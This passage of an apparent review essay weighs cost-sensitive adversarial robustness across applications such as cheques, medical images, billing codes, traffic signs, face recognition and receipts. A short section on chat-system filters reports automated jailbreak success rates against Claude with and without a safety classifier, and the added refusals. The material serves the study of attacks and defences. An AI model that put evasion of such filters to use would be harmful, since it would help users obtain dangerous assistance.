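The classes that were already hardest to classify lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes, one compact and one spread out. To resist attacks, a classifier must treat every example as if someone had already moved it towards the boundary, so the two classes are in effect closer together. Xu and colleagues prove that this shifts the best boundary towards the spread-out class, and the classifier makes fewer errors on the compact class but more on the spread-out one.

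One remedy is to give the weak class more weight, which resembles raising its cost in a matrix. When Xu and colleagues gave the class "deer" up to 4.5 times the weight of the others in the part of training that resists attacks, attackers could push fewer correctly classified deer over the boundary, but the network misclassified more unaltered deer. Training with larger alterations for that class made it more robust without adding those errors.

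Combining both remedies across all classes reduced the error rate under attack on the weakest CIFAR-10 class from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average error rate under attack also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, but errors on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On photographs of house numbers, which are closer to cheques, all of these error rates fell. So protecting the weakest class does not always make the average worse.

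A later comparison was less favourable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, tested this remedy and four others on CIFAR-10 with a different training method and another attack. These are three of the five:

| Method | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Xu and colleagues' remedy | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA, which adapts the training attack to each class | 50.8% | 27.6% |
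| DAFA, the new method | 49.1% | 30.5% |

Assuming the weakest class stayed the same throughout, the other nine classes lost an average of about 6 percentage points with Xu and colleagues' remedy and nearly 2 with DAFA. CFA raised both the average accuracy and the weakest class's accuracy on altered images, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 2 points. On a dataset with 100 classes, no method got the weakest class's accuracy above 2.4%.

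Lee and colleagues also found that the losses can differ between classes. Cats were the hardest of five classes when the other four were also animals, but the easiest when the other four were not. Under attack, the network mostly misclassified cats as other animals. DAFA therefore shifts protection to a weak class mainly from stronger classes that resemble it. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) likewise reports that networks confuse similar classes more often. For a cheque reader, this suggests that extra protection for 4s would weaken 9s more than 1s, and that a bank should look first for displacement among similar digits.

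Recent work suggests that the trade-off between classes is not always necessary. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) confirms that adversarial training often widens the differences between classes, but reports a better balance after changing the labels used in training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and finds that its method makes both groups more robust. Such gains are possible because existing networks are far from the best achievable performance. A network that had reached it could protect one class better only by performing worse elsewhere.

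None of these experiments used a cost matrix to decide which errors to ignore. Shen and colleagues did use one, to protect a single class. They accept that other classes may suffer, but their tables show accuracy under attack only for the protected class. The RAND results show that a cost-sensitive decision rule can lose more accuracy under attack than an ordinary one. The idea that cost-sensitive training makes zero-cost errors easier for an attacker to cause is still a conjecture, though a plausible one for classes that look alike.

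### Who sets the costs?

An operator has good reason to fill in the matrix with its own losses, as Zhang and Evans's definition of the costs allows, but this can leave out losses to people who neither run the software nor attack it. Take again the bank that loses $300 by overpaying a $401 cheque and $20 by underpaying a $701 one, and so needs a probability of 93.75% before it reads a doubtful digit as a 7. Suppose an underpaid customer also has to pay $100 in late fees on his rent. If the bank counts that money too, the threshold falls to 300/420, or about 71%. At a probability of 80%, a bank that counts only its own losses would pay $401, although the customer is probably owed $701 and paying $401 has the higher expected cost once his late fees are included.

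Making the operator pay for the harm would lead it to count the harm among its own costs. The US rule on encoding errors already does this between banks. Compensation works less well for injuries or for harm that nobody traces back to the software.

Xu and colleagues aim instead for every class to have about the same error rate, both with and without an attack. They worry that a hardened face-recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. Their goal conflicts with cost-sensitive robustness, which makes protection unequal on purpose. Unequal protection is easy to defend when the classes are digits and the costs are in dollars, but much harder when the errors fall on different groups of people and the operator alone decides whose errors count for less. But requiring equal error rates is also a choice about costs, because it gives a harmless confusion the same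 protection as a deadly one.

Even people who agree on whose losses count may find it hard to quantify them. Hartnett and colleagues describe the task as turning vague and loosely shared principles into an explicit matrix, and suggest studying what happens when the numbers in it are noisy.

### What can a defender do about doubtful costs?

If the cost of a miss is uncertain, overestimating it is often less harmful than underestimating it. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a lesion has a 5% chance of being malignant. If a miss really costs 100 but the clinic assumes 10, it dismisses the lesion at an expected cost of 5, when an alarm would have cost 0.95. If a miss really costs 10 but the clinic assumes 100, it raises an alarm at an expected cost of 0.95, when dismissing the lesion would have cost 0.5. The first mistake adds nine times as much expected cost as the second. But this calculation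 leaves out the attacker, and overestimating the cost of a miss is riskier when an attacker wants to cause false alarms.

A defender who fears displacement can instead give every error at least a small cost. Hartnett and colleagues' matrix has no zero-cost errors, and Shen and colleagues give a cost of 1 to errors that don't involve the protected class. Neither group tested whether this deters an attacker from switching. Giving every error a cost also removes the main advantage of a cost-sensitive certificate, which is that it can ignore errors with no cost.

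Using a range of costs avoids false precision. If doctors agree only that a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm lies between a 1% and a 9% probability of cancer. Whatever the exact ratio, the system should raise an alarm for any lesion above 9% and dismiss any below 1%, and a doctor can examine the rest. An attacker could still waste the doctor's time by pushing harmless lesions just above 1%. The Bayesian spam filters allowed for uncertainty about the spammer, but the experiments on cost-sensitive robustness all use a single value for each of the defender's costs.

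Publishing overall robustness alongside the cost-sensitive score would at least reveal which errors had become easier. *GF-Score* (2026) measures differences in robustness between the classes of a finished model, without retraining or attacking it. A score for each class would show that 4s had become less robust, but a bank would need scores for all 90 pairs of original and target digits to see whether 4s were now easier to turn into 7s or into 1s. Zhang and Evans's plots show that scoring every pair is feasible for small networks.

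The defender can also revise the costs as attackers adapt. Retraining may not take long. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that two more passes through the training data can make an unevenly robust model much fairer, with little loss of average accuracy. But that experiment evened out protection between classes and did not respond to an attacker who had changed his target. In the simulated spam game, both sides adapted over many rounds, but its designers updated the filter and left the costs fixed. A bank would also have to notice that forgers had moved on in time to revise its costs, but a 4 read as a 7 looks the same in its records whether a forger or bad handwriting caused it.

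## Which real applications justify the model?

Estimating costs, certifying against some errors and watching for attackers who change targets all take effort. The effort is worthwhile only if somebody would really alter an input to cause the errors that matter. An application resembles the cheque forger's case if it passes four tests:

- Motive: someone who controls the input profits from an error.
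- Direction: the profit depends on which class the software takes for which.
- Stable costs: the defender can estimate the costs, and they don't change too fast.
- Cheapest route: altering the input costs less than other ways of reaching the same end.

An application that fails one of these tests may need a different remedy. If nobody has a motive to cause errors, ordinary cost-sensitive learning can deal with unequal harm. If every error benefits the adversary equally, the defender should aim for overall robustness. If nobody can estimate the costs, the defender may have to rely on a rough ranking of them. If the adversary has an easier way to get what he wants, a hardened classifier won't stop him from using it.

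### Medical images and medical bills

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems by making changes to the images that were too small for people to see. They worked out the changes using the classifier itself in one test and a separately trained copy in another.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attack built on the classifier itself | Accuracy, attack built on a copy |
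|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas (diabetic eye disease) | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays (collapsed lung) | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin (melanoma) | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The attacks clearly work, but accuracy gives equal weight to mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma and missing a melanoma. Different people would want each error. A clinic that earns a fee for each operation gains when the software reports disease that isn't there. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever the software confirms a diagnosis, so it gains when the software misses the disease. A company testing a cancer drug would like the software to report smaller tumours after treatment. The right cost matrix therefore depends on who can alter the image before the software processes it, much as the payee and payer of a cheque have different matrices.

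None of these people sets out to harm the patient. A missed melanoma may be the worst error, but it's hard to see who would make money by causing one on purpose. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson considers attacks meant to hurt patients possible but not particularly likely. He points out that people have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and few seem to have wanted to do it.

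Some doctors have a motive to commit fraud, but altering images is not yet the obvious way to do it. One Florida dermatologist, later sentenced to 22 years in prison, performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures without having to deceive an image classifier. In 2019, Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used image software to approve payments. Even if insurers start using it, a dishonest clinic could first try sending a photograph of another patient's mole. The insurer could catch this by comparing the image with earlier ones, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The clinic might then tilt the camera or choose the most alarming of several photographs, which many doctors would find easier to justify than altering one.

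An insurer can also make alteration harder without changing the classifier. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, 2019) suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, so that an investigator can detect later changes. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a pattern stuck to the lens. In the 2018 experiments, such visible patches reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, even when the researchers designed them on a copy of the classifier. Patches cut from ordinary medical images left accuracy at 67.5% or more.

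Medical billing passes the tests much more easily. American doctors and hospitals describe each visit with codes, and insurers use automated fraud detectors to help decide which claims to pay. Some providers submit codes for more expensive services than they performed, a practice called upcoding. Others submit only accurate codes but choose the ones that insurers are more likely to accept. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to submit the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended submitting the codes for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

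The gain from a billing code is the fee attached to it, so an insurer can estimate the costs of misclassification in money, though it must update its estimates when fees or rules change. Altering each claim costs little, but finding combinations of codes that work is expensive. According to Finlayson, hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing. He concedes that the methods are technically "fairly boring", since most billing staff find them by trial and error. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, but described less formal manipulation as extremely common.

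### Traffic signs

Traffic signs don't justify the model as billing does, because misreading a sign can do grave harm but an attacker's profit is hard to find. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They had built the classifier themselves, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The most successful stickers worked in all 15 photographs, taken from different distances and angles. They also worked in 84.8% of the frames checked from video filmed in a car moving at up to 20 mph.

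The researchers knew everything about the classifier and cropped each image around the sign by hand. With random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the share of images read as the chosen speed limit fell to 70% on average, while the classifier misread 90% overall. Eykholt and colleagues argue that any misreading of a stop sign is a safety risk. That supports a cost matrix with the stop sign as a single seed class, though the entries should still differ, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a "yield" sign will probably slow down, but one that mistakes it for a speed limit may not.

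Results on real cars are mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing attacks worked every time against some functions of some commercial systems, but much less often than expected overall. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the signs they have detected.

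Such a memory could affect the two kinds of error differently. If the system remembers a stop sign after reading it correctly once, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the software in every frame. With a success rate of 84.8% per frame, he would hide it for ten frames only about 19% of the time, assuming the frames were independent. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there might need to fool it in only one frame. Adding the memory to prevent missed signs could therefore make false signs easier to plant.

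The larger problem is that the adversary has easier ways to attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Justin Gilmer and colleagues at Google and Princeton, points out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock over the stop sign or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind and careless drivers also knock them down.

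A driver has a clearer motive to fool a traffic camera, since he avoids a fine if it misreads his number plate. But almost any wrong reading helps him, so it matters little which wrong number the camera reads, unless the police fine that number's owner. Gilmer and colleagues add that a person can review the photograph and see the true number, so they expect the driver to prefer a spray or cover that hides the plate from people as well as software.

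### Faces

In face recognition, how much the direction of an error matters depends on what the adversary wants. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked recognition software with patterns printed on the frames of glasses. Their later paper on glasses, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), distinguishes impersonation, in which the wearer passes for a particular person, from dodging, in which he only avoids being recognised as himself.

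Suppose a building's system recognizes 1,000 people, of whom 20 are barred and 5 may enter the vault. The system can mistake one person for another in 999,000 ways. A barred visitor benefits if it mistakes him for any of the 980 people who aren't barred, but not if it mistakes him for another barred person. So 20 × 980 = 19,600 of the possible errors, or about 2%, would help a barred visitor. A thief who wants to get into the vault has to pass for one of the 5 people with access. If anyone without access could be the thief, 995 × 5 = 4,975 of the possible errors, or about 0.5%, would help a thief.

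Both matrices are sparse, which suits a cost-sensitive defence. But almost every error helps the barred visitor, so the defender has to protect 20 whole rows of the matrix, while for the vault the defender has to protect only five columns. The list of people who matter also changes whenever someone joins or leaves, so a network trained to protect five particular faces would need retraining more often than a cheque reader.

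The attacks also differ in difficulty. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews an experiment with glasses designed by a generative network. The software mistook the wearer for the intended person in an average of 67.58% of video frames, a lower success rate than for avoiding recognition. The share of frames doesn't translate directly into the chance of getting through a door, because the system may accept a single match or require several in a row.

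An attack built for one of these goals may do poorly at the other. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) studies ways for people to avoid recognition in photographs. It argues that earlier methods, which aimed to make the software identify the user as another chosen person, often protect privacy only weakly when judged by whether the software still recognises the user. They also invite abuse, since the user can choose whose identity to borrow. The person altering the image may be protecting himself from an unwelcome search. The operator's loss isn't obviously a loss to anyone else, and a cost matrix can't determine whether the operator deserves protection from him.

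Altered glasses are also a poor choice at a guarded entrance. The guard may compare the visitor with the picture of the person he claims to be, so Gilmer and colleagues think an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that deceives both the guard and the software. Glasses make more sense at an unattended door, but an attacker there could also use other methods, such as make-up or T-shirts. The 2026 review describes leading systems as highly vulnerable to T-shirt attacks.

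### Invoices, receipts and clinical notes

Companies increasingly read documents with models that accept both images and text. An employee who claims expenses resembles the dishonest payee, since he supplies the receipt and gains if the software reads $41 as $71. As on a cheque, the amount he gains depends on the place of the misread digit.

The drawer of a cheque sets its amount and will see how much left his account, but the shop that issued a receipt often never hears of the expense claim. An employee who wants $71 for a $41 receipt could therefore simply change the printed amount, and a later auditor would find nothing wrong with the image. If the receipt still shows $41 and the software misreads it as $71, the auditor would spot the overpayment at once, although the employee could blame the software. The misreading is therefore attractive mainly to someone who values an excuse more than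 concealment. A supplier has even less to gain from a misread invoice if the customer checks each invoice against its order.

There is also little evidence on such models. Tests by Choi and colleagues on untampered cheques suggest that checking whether two fields agree may be a weak safeguard on any document that states its total twice. The tests don't show how easily a claimant could choose which error occurs.

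Written notes may offer an easier way to influence a decision. According to Finlayson, insurers had begun to apply language software to doctors' notes by 2019. His *Science* article describes a hypothetical system that refuses opioid prescriptions when a patient's record suggests a high risk of abuse. A doctor could turn a high risk score into a low one by writing "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and making a similar change to the wording about alcohol. This example would pass the direction test, because only a lower score helps the doctor, but the costs are hard to agree on. The doctor may be selling drugs or trying to treat a patient in severe pain, and the software receives the same words in both cases.

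### Filters on chat systems

The operator of a chat system may use a classifier to block requests for dangerous help. Some users try to get harmful requests past it, but hardly anyone tries to have a harmless request refused, so the threat model is one-sided, as with malware. Needless refusals still matter, because they annoy users and may deny them information they have every right to.

Anthropic published error rates for such a filter in February 2025. In an automated test of 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden help from its Claude model, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the filter raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

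These rates allow a rough calculation of when the filter is worth having. If there is one harmful attempt for every 10,000 harmless conversations, the filter causes about 38 extra refusals and prevents about 0.82 successful attempts. Ignoring the cost of running it, the filter is worthwhile if one harmful success does more harm than about 47 needless refusals. A request about weapons would easily meet that standard, but a request for a rude poem might not. The calculation assumes that real attempts succeed as often as the artificial ones, which the test can't establish.

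The costs are the weak point, because the harm from one answer can range from nothing to a catastrophe. A single cost for mistaking a harmful request for a harmless one would therefore be nearly meaningless. An operator could assign different costs to several classes of request, but would still have to guess at rare and very large harms. The cost of a mistake also depends on the attacker's alternatives. If another model without a filter gives the same help, blocking the request inconveniences the attacker but doesn't prevent the harm.

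### Do attackers need small changes?

Most experiments on cost-sensitive robustness limit the adversary to small alterations, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that this limit rarely matches a real attack. They found that well over fifty papers on defences use much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input, changes it within a fixed limit, and wins if the classifier misclassifies the result. They looked for a product or service whose attackers needed an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

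Some real attackers may benefit from making subtle changes, but they don't depend on it. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers create whole images from scratch. Malware writers can change their programs however they like, as long as the programs still work.

A defence built for small changes can fail completely against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for MNIST digits that nobody had yet beaten with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the network failed on every image. In another test, they added a line at a random angle, and half of the successful attacks needed no more than six tries. A clerk would notice a line across a cheque, but in many systems no person checks the images.

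This criticism applies to the perturbation budget, but some errors matter more than others whatever the budget is. A spammer who rewrites his whole message still wants only one of the two possible errors, as does a doctor who picks a different billing code. Gilmer and colleagues count every labelling error equally only "for simplicity", and they note that losing an important email is worse than letting spam through. The criticism does make the certificates less useful, since a proof about changes of up to 0.2 per pixel doesn't cover a rewritten message. Cost-based thresholds, monotone classifiers and models of the adversary's profit don't need the changes to be small.

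Unequal costs can justify a defence that would not be worthwhile if all errors cost the same. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened model makes more errors than an ordinary one on honest inputs but fewer under attack. When every error counts equally, the hardened model is the better choice only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. If each error under attack costs ten times as much as an error on an honest input, that threshold falls to about 0.8%. These figures apply only to attackers who stay within the experiment's budget.

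### What attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared research with practice. Most attacks in research papers use the gradient of the classifier's score to find changes that will fool it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

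The researchers then examined a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades. So attackers were finding the detector's weak spots, apparently without using the mathematics in the research papers.

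Facebook's spam defences also differ from the usual experiment, which attacks a single network. They have several layers that mix learned models with other techniques, and the early layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many attempts. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped him. A successful attack on a single network shows only that one part of such a system is weak.

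Apruzzese and colleagues also found that researchers seldom work out what an attack costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's labour. Counting queries can be misleading because it leaves out time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might prefer the second method. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for threat models based on costs, which is close to what researchers already attempt with game-theoretic models of spam and payment fraud.

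The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't use gradients, and companies have little reason to publicise a successful attack, even if they recognise one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is more sceptical of supposed real-world cases. Two of the common faults it lists are that the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal and that academics carried it out without any malicious purpose.

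More recent work has not changed this picture much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the claim doesn't rest on a new search of more recent incidents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not compute gradients but suggests that they could use trial and error instead, so a defender who is safe only because attackers lack gradients may not be safe for long.

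The table applies the four tests to each case. The entries are judgements, and several would change if insurers began approving claims from images or banks stopped checking cheques by eye.

| Application | Does someone who controls the input profit? | Does the profit depend on the error? | Can the defender estimate stable costs? | Is altering the input the cheapest route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheques | Yes, the payee | Yes, only larger amounts pay | Yes, in money | Doubtful, since older forgery brings in more |
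| Malware | Yes, its author | Yes, only misses pay | Roughly, as damage varies widely | Often, if the detector is easy to mislead |
| Spam | Yes, the sender | Yes, only misses pay | Roughly | Yes, rewording costs little |
| Payment fraud | Yes, the fraudster | Yes, and it grows with the payment | Yes, in money | Often, since he supplies many of the details |
| Medical billing | Yes, the provider | Yes, through the fee for each code | Yes, until fees or rules change | Yes, choosing other codes costs little |
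| Medical images sent to insurers | Only if payment depends on the software | Yes, but clinics and insurers want opposite errors | Fees yes, harm to patients poorly | Not while swapping or selecting images works |
| Traffic signs | No clear profit, only sabotage | The harm does | Only as a rough ranking | No, removing the sign is easier |
| Faces, avoiding recognition | Yes | Little, as almost any other identity will do | Poorly | Sometimes, but an ordinary disguise may do |
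| Faces, impersonation | Yes | Yes, only certain identities help | Partly, as access rights change | Perhaps at an unattended door |
| Invoices and receipts | Yes, the claimant or supplier | Yes, only larger amounts pay | Yes, in money | Doubtful, since a false document may be easier |
| Chat filters | Yes, some users | Yes, only a harmful request that passes pays | Poorly, as harm ranges from none to extreme | Depends on whether other sources give the same help |
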